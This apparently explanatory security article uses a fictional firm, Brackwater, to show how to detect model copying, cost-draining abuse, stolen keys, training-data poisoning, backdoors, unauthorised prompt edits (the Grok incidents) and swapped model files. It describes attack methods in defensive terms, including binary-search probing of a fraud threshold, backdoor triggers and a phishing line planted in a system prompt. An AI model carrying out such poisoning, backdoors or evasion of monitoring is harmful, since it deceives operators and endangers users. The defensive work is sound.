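Someone copying a language model needs many varied answers. The requests are likely to follow a template in which only the subject changes, ask for long answers or step-by-step reasoning, and arrive at a steady rate day and night. Few are follow-up questions, because no person is reading the answers as they come in. A company testing a model on thousands of prepared questions produces similar traffic, so even the full text may not show the customer's intent.

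In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a heavy user could easily reach in a month.

For the rented chatbot model, only the provider can compare traffic across all its customers. Brackwater has to watch for copying of its own fraud model, and copying can take very few requests. Suppose a fraudster wants to know the largest payment below £1,000 that the model will let through at a certain shop. The fraudster tries £500. If Brackwater blocks it, the fraudster tries £250, and if that goes through, £375. Each attempt halves the range, so after ten the fraudster knows the limit to within about £1 (1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.98).

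Real fraud models use more than the amount, so copying one fully would take far more attempts, but a thief with stolen cards may need only this one number. Ten payments are too few to show up as a surge. Brackwater can find them by searching its own log of transactions and scores for a series of amounts in which each change is about half the previous one, with some payments accepted and others refused.

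### Requests that use up money or capacity

Some users try to make a system expensive or unavailable, while others want free computing. For example, The Hacker News mentions people who manipulate customer-support chatbots into writing code for them. In both cases, the number of requests can stay close to normal while the number of tokens rises sharply.

Suppose Brackwater's chatbot handles 10,000 requests a day, each about as long as the payout question, for a daily total of about $118 at the prices assumed earlier. Someone sends 150 messages, each with 100,000 tokens of pasted text and an instruction that produces an 8,000-token answer. Each message costs $0.70, or $105 in total. This raises the number of requests by only 1.5% but the day's bill by 89%, so Brackwater needs separate alerts for input tokens, output tokens and estimated cost.

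A long conversation can have the same effect without any long messages, because the model reprocesses all the earlier messages with every new question. If each turn adds *k* tokens, the total input over *n* turns is *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A script that keeps one conversation going for 200 turns of 500 tokens uses about 10 million input tokens, which cost about $50. Each message looks small, so Brackwater can see the fault only by adding up the tokens by session tag. A cap on conversation length would prevent it.

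Attacks on capacity can be harder to see because providers limit how much a customer may use each minute. Once traffic reaches that quota, the provider rejects further requests, and the count of successful ones stops rising. A dashboard that shows only successful requests then has a flat line while shopkeepers can no longer get an answer, so Brackwater counts rejected requests as well.

A thief using a stolen key can hit the same quota. AWS warns that some thieves then request an increase, which leaves a "RequestServiceQuotaIncrease" entry in CloudTrail. Companies rarely make these requests, and Brackwater checks each one with the team that supposedly sent it.

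### Many small accounts

Providers usually defend against heavy use by limiting each account, and attackers usually get round the limit by opening more accounts. An attacker who wants to send *N* requests in *D* days, with a limit of *L* requests per account per day, needs *N*/(*L* × *D*) accounts. A million requests in ten days, at 500 per account per day, takes 200 accounts. If Brackwater cut the limit to 50, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts, which a script may be able to open in an afternoon, and honest customers would start hitting the limit.

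TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who ran premium models in a victim's cloud through short-lived service accounts, repeatedly replacing them to get around rate limits. The intruder also watched the billing pages to see how much the victim was being charged. A limit on total use across the cloud account would work here, while limits on each service account would achieve little. The audit log would show the same identity repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts.

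Separate customers have no such common parent, so a security team has to look for features that their accounts share:

| Shared feature | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Payment card | one owner with several shops |
| Source address or hosting company | an office or a commercial VPN (a service that hides users' addresses) |
| Sign-up within the same hour | a trade fair or an advertising campaign |
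| Prompt template | a template that many people copied from a website |
| Rises and pauses in traffic at the same moments | opening hours, or an outage that affected everyone |

In its February report, Anthropic described accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Coordinated timing is hard to disguise when one program divides a job among many accounts, because the accounts all tend to stop when the program fails and resume when somebody restarts it.

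The attackers in both the Perplexity and the decoy-key cases tried to look like many separate users. Perplexity's attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. The thief that hrbrmstr followed used six servers in six days, and on each run the software used between 43 and 473 false names, many of them belonging to well-known AI crawlers. Each run still began with the same kind of probe and searched for files from a list of places where keys were likely to be found. Such patterns are more reliable evidence than a program's stated name, which its author can change at will.

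Shared features can also mislead, because unrelated accounts sometimes match by chance. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a one in 1,000 chance of using the same prompt template and a one in 200 chance of having signed up in the same hour. If the features are independent, the chance of both is only one in 200,000. But 10,000 customers form about 50 million pairs, so around 250 pairs would match on both features by coincidence. Brackwater should look for larger groups, such as twenty accounts that all match one another.

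A group of that size is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it may have an innocent common cause. For example, twenty shops could share an accountant who set up all their accounts on the same morning and gave them the same list of questions to ask. Brackwater therefore first applies one combined limit to the group and has an analyst look at it, which slows an attacker down without locking out twenty shops.

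## How is an unapproved dataset upload noticed?

A stolen key mostly costs Brackwater money, but a bad training file can produce a fraud model that lets certain payments through. Sotiropoulos defines *data poisoning* as putting malicious data into a training dataset to damage an AI system's performance or behaviour.

New data can enter an AI system by four routes, which leave different records:

| Route | Event to look for | Recorded by default? |
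| --- | --- | --- |
| Training storage | storage data event, such as "PutObject" | not on AWS |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | the file upload, then the job that uses the file | the job is, on Bedrock; file records vary by provider |
| The document store that a chatbot searches | an update to the store's index | depends on the software |
| User feedback | an entry in the application's own feedback log | only if the company builds one |

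AWS gives "PutObject" as an example of a storage data event, but a rule that matches only that name will miss some uploads. Large files are usually uploaded in parts, and the upload ends with a "CompleteMultipartUpload" event. Copying a file from another folder produces a "CopyObject" event. Brackwater's rule covers all three events.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer first uploads a file and then starts a job that uses it. The sample file record in OpenAI's documentation contains an ID, a purpose, a file name, a size and a time, but not a hash or the uploader's identity. A customer who wants to check the file later has to calculate the hash before uploading the file and store the hash with the ID. OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and plans to end new self-serve jobs for everyone else on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will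 run until OpenAI retires the base models.

On Bedrock, AWS logs fine-tuning jobs by default and sends a notice when a job changes state, which is convenient for alerts. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock events* lists delivery of these notices as "best effort", so a missing notice doesn't prove that no job ran.

### Matching each upload to an approval

Brackwater keeps a list of approved files. Each month one engineer exports the transactions to a file and calculates its hash. A second engineer reviews the file and adds an entry to the list with the hash, the account that may upload the file, the destination folder and the time window for the upload. The list is stored in the separate log account, where the people who upload files can't edit it.

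When an upload event arrives, a program does the following:

1. It takes the uploader, destination and time from the event.
2. It reads the file in storage and calculates its hash.
3. It looks for an approval with that hash.
4. If it finds one, it compares the uploader, destination and time.
5. It raises an alert if there is no approval or if anything differs.

The program must check the hash because anyone can copy a file name. Suppose the approved file for November arrives at 18:05 and passes. At 18:12 an intruder with the engineer's stolen login uploads a different file under the same name, replacing the first. The account, destination and time match the approval, but the hash does not.

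An honest mistake can produce the same alert. Suppose that at 18:12 the engineer notices 212 duplicate rows, deletes them, and uploads the corrected file without asking for a new approval. Again, the only discrepancy is that the file's hash doesn't match the approved one.

The analyst compares the new file with the approved one to tell an engineer's correction from an intruder's change. This is possible only if the storage keeps old versions of overwritten files. The engineer's correction only removes 212 rows, whereas the intruder's file changes 300 payments from "fraud" to "genuine". The analyst also phones the engineer, because an intruder with the engineer's stolen login might be able to answer a chat message. If the engineer made the change, a colleague reviews the file and approves the new hash.

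Other mismatches also have both malicious and innocent explanations:

| What differs | Possible attack | Possible honest cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploader | a stolen account | a colleague covering a holiday |
| Destination | copying card data to a folder that outsiders can read | a typing error |
| Time | putting back last year's file, so that the model doesn't learn recent fraud patterns | running the monthly update early |

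The old file in the last row has a valid approval from last year, so a check that compared only hashes would let it through.

An alert that takes ten minutes would arrive at 18:22, just after the training job starts but long before the new model goes into service. Brackwater also has the training job itself calculate the file's hash and stop if the file isn't on the list. This catches a file that somebody swaps between the first check and the start of training, and it works even if the upload produced no event.

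Access rules can reduce the number of alerts. At Brackwater nobody can approve their own upload. The company could also let only the export program write to the training folder and give engineers read-only access. Nobody could then use an engineer's stolen login to replace the file, and any attempt by a person to write there would be suspicious. Corrections would take longer, since the engineer would have to fix the export and run it again.

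An approval shows only that the file is the one somebody reviewed. If the payment database already contained false labels, or the reviewer missed something, the bad file will still have a valid hash.

### When there is no approval list

A company without such a list can look for unusual accounts instead. Detection software learns which accounts normally work with datasets and raises an alert when a different one does. The security company Palo Alto Networks documents two such rules. *Unusual AI dataset modification* covers changes to datasets, and *Suspicious AI Dataset Download* covers downloads by accounts that don't usually touch dataset files.

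| Event | Severity |
| --- | --- |
| Unusual change to a dataset | Low |
| The same, from an internal network address | Informational |
| Download by an account that doesn't usually touch datasets | Low |
| The same, if it is the account's first | Medium |

Both rules learn from 30 days of activity, need 14 days of data before they start working, and suppress repeat alerts for five days. They also need the cloud's audit logs. On AWS, those logs probably have to include the optional storage data events.

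The 30-day period is sometimes too short for Brackwater, which uploads on the last day of each month. In the seven months with 31 days, the previous upload is 31 days old, so a detector with only 30 days of history would treat the regular upload as new behaviour if the engineer does nothing else with datasets.

The five-day pause can also hide further changes by the same account. If an analyst closes Monday's alert as routine, those changes may raise no new alert until Saturday. The lower rating for internal addresses presumably cuts false alarms, but it would also apply to a dishonest employee or an intruder on an office laptop.

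A first download rates higher than a change because it may be the earlier warning. An intruder has to read a dataset before they can alter it convincingly. At Brackwater, a stranger downloading card transactions is also a serious data leak.

This kind of rule would probably miss the intruder at 18:12, who used the account of an engineer who uploads files every month. The approval check would flag that upload but would never flag a stranger who only reads the data. Brackwater runs both, and treats a "Low" alert as urgent if the account is less than a day old.

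When an account changes a dataset, Palo Alto Networks advises analysts to find out which models the change affected and what else the account did. Brackwater can quickly identify the affected models because its model registry stores the hash of the training file with each model version.

### Why one small upload matters

Brackwater's monthly file has about two million rows, so the intruder's 300 changes affect 0.015% of them. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied an attacker would need more bad data as datasets grew. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in the largest experiment of its kind at the time.

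In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion *parameters* (weights). They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to try to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, the *trigger*. The behaviour here was writing gibberish.

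The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model.

In the same study, the researchers also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to Brackwater's situation. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

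However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen data into the training set at all. If so, effort is well spent on controlling uploads.

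Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the thresholds it reports differ widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned examples, for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an AI agent misuse its tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000. The threshold seems to depend on the behaviour and the model, so Brackwater can't pick a number of changed rows that is safe to ignore.

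Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor from a model's first training would survive the later training that turns it into a useful product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that it can. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) did so on 13%.

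The attack weakened at lower rates of poisoning, and 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much text as the 250 documents. But the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Brackwater starts from a model that somebody else trained, so its upload log can't reveal a backdoor that was already there.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, which is the most awkward result for anyone who checks files one at a time. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that contained a certain name, and never on the others.

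The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples all contain both the task and the trigger, so the model can't learn from them which one goes with the hidden behaviour. The clean examples contain the same task without the trigger, so only the trigger can account for the behaviour.

The language models in these experiments were small, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. None of the studies here tested a fraud model. The closest comparison may be a small image classifier that Clarke and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits, which showed the same effect. For Brackwater, the practical lesson is to test the model trained on the complete training set, because a trial run on November's file alone could miss the problem.

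### What scanning the file can find

Companies that offer fine-tuning scan customers' files, mainly to stop customers from removing a model's safeguards. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that ten training examples were enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older page about its Azure service, describes two checks. Before training, software scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the training job fails if there is too much. After training, the service holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its release if too many answers are harmful. Neither check would help Brackwater, because a row that calls a fraudulent payment "genuine" contains nothing violent or hateful.

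Scanners also reject harmless files. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the service refused data it had accepted before. Another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes a dataset that first produced a model that passed OpenAI's safety tests and later, with the same settings, produced one that failed them. A reply in that thread mentions an update to prevent this. These two complaints don't show how common the problem is, but a rejected file is weak evidence of an attack.

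*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a more thorough method, in which an AI agent investigated each fine-tuning job and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent could read the training file, question the model before and after training, and run tests. The test cases included eight attacks that basic content scanning had missed and five harmless fine-tuned models.

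| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% |
| The training file only | 23.1% |
| All its tools | 56.2% |

The false positive rate is the share of audits of harmless models in which the agent wrongly flagged the model. The researchers audited each of the five harmless models 20 times, so 1% is one audit in 100. When they allowed no false positives, the agent with all its tools caught only 6.2% of attacks and one with fewer tools caught 45.3%, so the 56.2% is a rough figure.

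Even if the agent performs as well as reported, it would create a lot of work for a large provider. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would flag five or six of them, along with about 100 harmless ones.

Harmless-looking files can pass because most scanners judge one example at a time. In some attacks, each example is harmless alone, but together they form a harmful pattern. In others, the harmful part is in code that the scanner can't read, or is too small a share of the file to stand out. The finished model may also behave well until someone uses the right trigger, so questioning it without other clues caught little. The agent did better when it could study the file for clues and use them to test the model.

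Reading samples of the file wouldn't help Brackwater much either. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of the two million rows at random has about a 14% chance of seeing any of the 300 altered ones. The reviewer would need to read more than 15,000 rows for a 90% chance, and might not recognise an altered row anyway.

Brackwater has a better option because it still has the original records. A program compares every row with the payment database and raises an alert if a payment doesn't exist there or has a different label. This check finds all 300 changes within minutes, but it can't find false labels that were in the database before the export.

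### Help pages and customer feedback

The chatbot looks up answers in Brackwater's help pages rather than getting its data in one large monthly file, so a changed page can affect the next customer who asks, without any training. An attacker also needs very few pages. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites an experiment in which five malicious documents per question made the system give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

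Brackwater has about 400 help pages, and they change rarely, so it can approve each version by its hash. A chatbot that also searched outside websites couldn't work this way. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest recording where each new document came from, whether it has a valid digital signature and how much the company trusts the source. They also suggest comparing the index before and after every update to look for sudden additions or deletions and for many near-identical documents.

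Feedback is harder to control because the company wants strangers to send it. When the fraud model blocks a payment, the shopkeeper can mark it as genuine, and the correction goes into the next month's training file. A fraudster who runs a shop can therefore mark fraudulent payments as genuine. The approval check won't detect this, because the export program creates the file in the normal way.

Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for sudden shifts in feedback, such as a 400% rise in top ratings from one region, and for entries that arrive at fixed intervals, which suggests a script. A patient attacker can avoid both signs. For example, five shops that each send fewer than two false corrections a day would produce 250 in a month.

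Brackwater therefore waits until cardholders have had time to dispute a payment before it uses the shopkeeper's correction for training. It also counts how often each shop's corrections turn out to be wrong. Because of the wait, the model keeps blocking some honest customers for weeks longer than it would if it learned from corrections straight away.

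## How are unauthorised edits to hyperparameters, prompts and model files caught?

An intruder can damage the fraud model without touching its training data, by changing the hyperparameters that control how it learns or by replacing the trained model file. The chatbot is easier to alter because much of its behaviour depends on a few settings and a one-page prompt.

| What changes | Example at Brackwater | Likely effect | When it takes effect |
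| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 becomes 0.002 | the update overwrites much of what the model had learned | with the next model version |
| Passes over the data | 3 become 30 | the model memorises November's payments and judges new ones worse | with the next model version |
| Weight of a data source | shopkeepers' corrections count 20 times instead of once | 250 false corrections have the influence of 5,000 | with the next model version |
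| Safety filter's cut-off | the chatbot blocks answers with a leak score above 0.99 instead of 0.70 | more personal data gets out | at once |
| Sampling temperature | 0.2 becomes 1 | the chatbot makes more random mistakes | at once |
| System prompt | a new line sends shopkeepers to a fake login page | thieves collect passwords | at once |
| Model file | another file replaces version 15 | whatever the new file's author trained it to do | when a server next loads the file |

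*Sampling temperature* controls how often a language model picks an unlikely token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90% and a wrong one has 10%. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the wrong token one time in ten. At 0.2, it does so about once in 59,000 times.

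The learning rate, the number of passes and the weight of a data source are *training settings*, which affect customers only through a new model. Brackwater has about 15 hours after the monthly job starts to notice a wrong learning rate. The filter's cut-off, the temperature and the system prompt are *serving settings*, which take effect from the next request. A bad system prompt left in place for an hour at midday affects about 1,200 answers.

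A replaced model file can go unused for days, because a running server keeps the old model in memory. If traffic rises and the system starts extra servers, they load the new file while the older ones keep using the approved model. Only some payments then go through the wrong model, which makes the fault harder to recognise.

### Comparing the running settings with the approved ones

Brackwater keeps its approved settings in *version control* software, which stores every version of a file and records who changed it. To change a setting, an engineer proposes an edit and a colleague approves it. The *release pipeline*, which automatically tests and installs new versions, then copies the edit to the live system. People don't normally edit the live settings directly.

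The approved file also lists the fraud model's training settings and the hashes of its data and model files. Sotiropoulos calls this kind of catalogue a *machine learning bill of materials*, covering models, datasets, parameters and training configurations.

Every minute, a program in the separate log account does the following:

1. It reads the settings that the live system is using.
2. It lists every difference from the approved version.
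3. It checks whether a release in progress explains the difference.
4. If nothing does, it raises an alert.

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen administrator's login to edit the chatbot at 14:20:10. In the comparison below, a minus sign marks an approved line that is missing from the live system, and a plus sign marks a line that nobody approved.

```
  temperature: 0.2
- filter_cutoff: 0.70
+ filter_cutoff: 0.99
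  system_prompt:
    Never ask for a password.
+   If a payout is late, send the user to the
+   login page at payout-check.example.
```

The alert contains the difference and a few facts from other records:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Severity | high |
| Time of alert | 14:21:00 |
| What differs | chatbot filter cut-off; chatbot system prompt |
| Account and address | "admin-07", from an address new to Brackwater |
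| Approved change | none |
| Answers sent since the edit | 17 |

The comparison shows what changed but not who changed it, so the program takes the account and address from the audit log.

An honest engineer can trigger the same alert by fixing a broken prompt in a hurry. Brackwater allows one person to make an emergency edit, but the alert stays open until a colleague approves the edit. Releases also cause brief differences because servers don't all update at the same moment, so the program accepts either the new or the previous version for ten minutes after a release.

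Brackwater could avoid even those 17 answers by having the gateway refuse any request whose system prompt has an unapproved hash. But a mistake in the list of approved hashes would then take the whole chatbot offline. A company would probably accept that risk if its chatbot can move money, but might not if the chatbot only answers questions about opening hours.

The comparison should use the text that reaches the model. Brackwater's server assembles the system prompt from several files, so a check of one file could miss a line from another. The gateway therefore hashes the assembled prompt as each request passes. If the prompt includes the date or the shop's name, the gateway has to remove these first, or almost every request will produce a new hash.

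Checking at the gateway also helps against an attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which an intruder edits the system prompt in a running server's memory but leaves the files on disk unchanged. For companies that run models on their own servers, they recommend watching for debugging tools that attach to the model's process. They also suggest monitoring the settings that determine which model file a server loads.

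When a training job starts, the program reads the settings from the job itself rather than from an engineer's tracking system. The tracking system may hold only the intended settings, and an intruder could change the job without changing that record.

### Grok's system prompt

The best-known public example of an unauthorised prompt change involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. xAI had two such cases within three months.

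In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the employee had not asked anyone to confirm the change. xAI removed the line after several users, who could read the prompt, pointed it out. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the system was working as it should, although the edit was caught only because people outside the company happened to look.

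Somebody changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, says that the edit directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to answer unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that one user got such an answer after asking about a picture of a dog.

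Users and reporters exposed the change, starting with Aric Toler of the *New York Times*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI said that the edit had bypassed its existing review process for prompt changes. The company made three promises:

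- It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, on duty day and night, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI didn't name the person responsible, publish the altered text or explain how the edit got past the review. The last of these would have been the most useful to other companies. A comparison like Brackwater's would probably have raised an alert within minutes, as long as the person who made the edit couldn't also switch off the comparison.

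Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a faulty update and did not describe it as unauthorised. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a change to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had reactivated old instructions. One of them was to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

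The update was live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon. xAI said it had noticed the bad answers that morning, so it took at least three hours to disable the chatbot. The promised monitoring team should have been in place by then, but either it wasn't or it couldn't stop the chatbot quickly.

Publishing the prompts didn't help either, because the sentence about offending people appears nowhere in xAI's published prompt history, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the published copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. A check of the published file would have missed the edit, but a hash of the assembled prompt would have changed at 11 p.m.

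Publishing the prompt did make a later edit visible. After users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI added a line beginning "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". Willison links to the public record of that edit, which shows what changed and when.

A chatbot's behaviour can also change while its prompt stays the same. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or an extra filter could explain this, so a company needs to compare its model version and filters as well as its prompt. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports an episode from August 2026 that Grok attributed to prompt injection. A chatbot's account of its own faults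 is weak evidence, but if prompt injection was the cause, comparing settings would have shown no difference.

### Checking the model's files

Brackwater can only check that a model file is the one somebody approved, because nobody can spot a problem by reading several billion weights. It usually compares the file's hash with the one in the approved list. If the two differ, the server does not load the model.

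As with a training file, a matching hash doesn't show that the file was the right one to begin with. Nesbitt's *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) describes the same limit for software packages. An intruder who can edit the list of hashes can replace both the file and its hash.

A *digital signature* makes it harder for an intruder to replace both a file and its list of hashes without being caught. The publisher signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the new list.

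The main open standard for detecting unauthorised edits to model files is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the model's package with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The package can include the weights, the configuration, the datasets and the *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens.

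Signing only the weights doesn't protect a model's other files. Many language models come with a *template*, a small file that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages before the model reads them. People often edit these files after the weights are signed, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such unsigned files. Signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack, but open model-sharing sites rarely do this, according to the paper.

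OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July interview with the project's leader Mihai Maruseac, reports that version 1 came out in April 2025 and version 1.1 around October, with version 1.2 due soon. Maruseac's group was also planning a version 2 that would put every signed statement about a model into one file. These statements could include test results, or a record that one model is a *quantised* copy of another, with its weights stored less precisely to save memory.

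Quantising a model produces a new file with a new hash, so the original signature no longer applies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this problem. Brackwater quantises its fraud model before release, so it signs the quantised file, which is the one its servers load.

Several large publishers already sign their models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has a system that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

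Fewer companies check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. When a KServe server starts, it often downloads its model from ordinary file storage after all the platform's security checks have finished, so it loads the file even if an intruder has replaced it.

Kliukovkin proposed having the program that downloads the model check the files against a hash the operator had written into the configuration. If they didn't match, the server would refuse to start. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the paper came out.

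Delay is a common objection to checking large models, but it seems a poor reason to skip a check at loading time. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, which would be under three seconds for a 40-minute download. A separate pass afterwards added up to 53%, or about 21 minutes for the same download. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues, however, that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify the largest models at every stage.

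The check detects only changes made before it runs. In KServe, another program with access to the same files could change them afterwards, and a server that partly restarts may reload them without a new check. Keeping the files on read-only storage reduces this risk. Chip makers and others are also working on ways to prove what is running at a given moment. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed a standard for doing this with AI agents.

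### Changes that don't come from the release pipeline

A model registry normally changes only when the release pipeline adds a version or puts one into service. Zhang and colleagues propose an alert for any new upload or moved label that doesn't come from the pipeline's own account. In their example, the label "latest" marks the newest model in the registry. An intruder with stolen credentials uploads a poisoned model under that label, and the application loads it the next time it restarts.

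The rule suits Brackwater because its registry changes only a few times a month. If an engineer's account moves the "in service" label at 23:40, the alert can fire without a baseline of normal activity. The engineer may only be rolling back to an older model during a fault, so Brackwater has built rollbacks into the pipeline too. As a result, legitimate work almost never triggers the rule.

If an intruder overwrites the model file directly in storage, the registry shows no change, and only the optional storage data events record the overwrite. The hash check at loading time still catches the new file. Brackwater's servers also request a model by its hash, never by a label such as "latest", so moving the label doesn't affect them.

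Zhang and colleagues also suggest tracing a new model back to a successful run of the pipeline and measuring how far its weights have moved from those of the previous version. This distance is usually calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A learning rate ten times too high would probably make it unusually large, but the 300 false labels in the earlier example might not, since they make up so little of the training data. Zhang and colleagues don't test the measure, so Brackwater uses it only as a reason to look more closely.

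### Approved changes, stolen pipelines and busy researchers

If an employee proposes a harmful change and a colleague approves it, the live system matches the approved version, so no alert fires. The company itself can also approve a change that its users object to. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and users complained of a shift to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Comparing settings would not have caught this instruction, because it was xAI's own.

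*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists unsafe policy changes among the things a dishonest insider can do, and its suggested defences include approval workflows and dividing duties between people. Brackwater requires two people other than the author to approve any change to the system prompt, the filter or the fraud model's settings. This stops one dishonest employee, but it is less effective if reviewers approve long edits without reading them. Brackwater therefore asks for small edits, each with a sentence on what should change for customers.

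Before each release, the pipeline also asks the chatbot 200 standard questions and shows the reviewers which answers have changed. A line about a fake login page would change the answers about late payouts. An instruction that applies only on Sundays would pass a test run on a Thursday, so the reviewers still have to read the text.

An intruder who takes over the release pipeline is harder to detect. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) points out that when an ordinary software registry signs whatever people upload, a release made with a stolen credential gets the same signature as a legitimate one. Zhang and colleagues' registry rule also misses the intruder's change, because it comes from the authorised account.

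Short-lived credentials limit the damage an intruder can do. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a free signing service that gives the training program a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The service records each signature in a log, which the company can search for models signed in its name without permission. An intruder who controls the pipeline can still request a new certificate and sign a model, but the log will record that signature.

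Brackwater also matches every pipeline run to an approved change. The approvals come from the version-control system, and the pipeline's account can't create them. If the pipeline releases a fraud model on 12 December without an approval, the alert fires even though the signature is valid. The intruder would need to take over the pipeline and two reviewers' accounts to get past this check.

Research teams cause the opposite problem, because they change settings as a routine part of their work. Suppose six engineers each run 20 experiments a day and change three settings in each. Alerting on every change would produce 360 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, and analysts would soon stop reading them.

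Brackwater separates the two kinds of work:

| | Experiments | Production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change settings | any engineer on the team | only the release pipeline |
| Approval | none | two people |
| What raises an alert | access to live systems; unusually high cost | any unexplained difference |
| What the company records | every setting of every run | every setting, with its approval |

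An engineer can't copy an experimental model directly into service. The pipeline first retrains it from the approved data and settings, which takes about three and a half hours. Retraining removes any tampering with the experimental file, but not a bad setting that the engineer copied into the approved configuration. It would be too expensive for a company whose models take weeks to train, so that company has to protect the original training run in the same way as a live system.

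### How much evidence is there of hyperparameter tampering?

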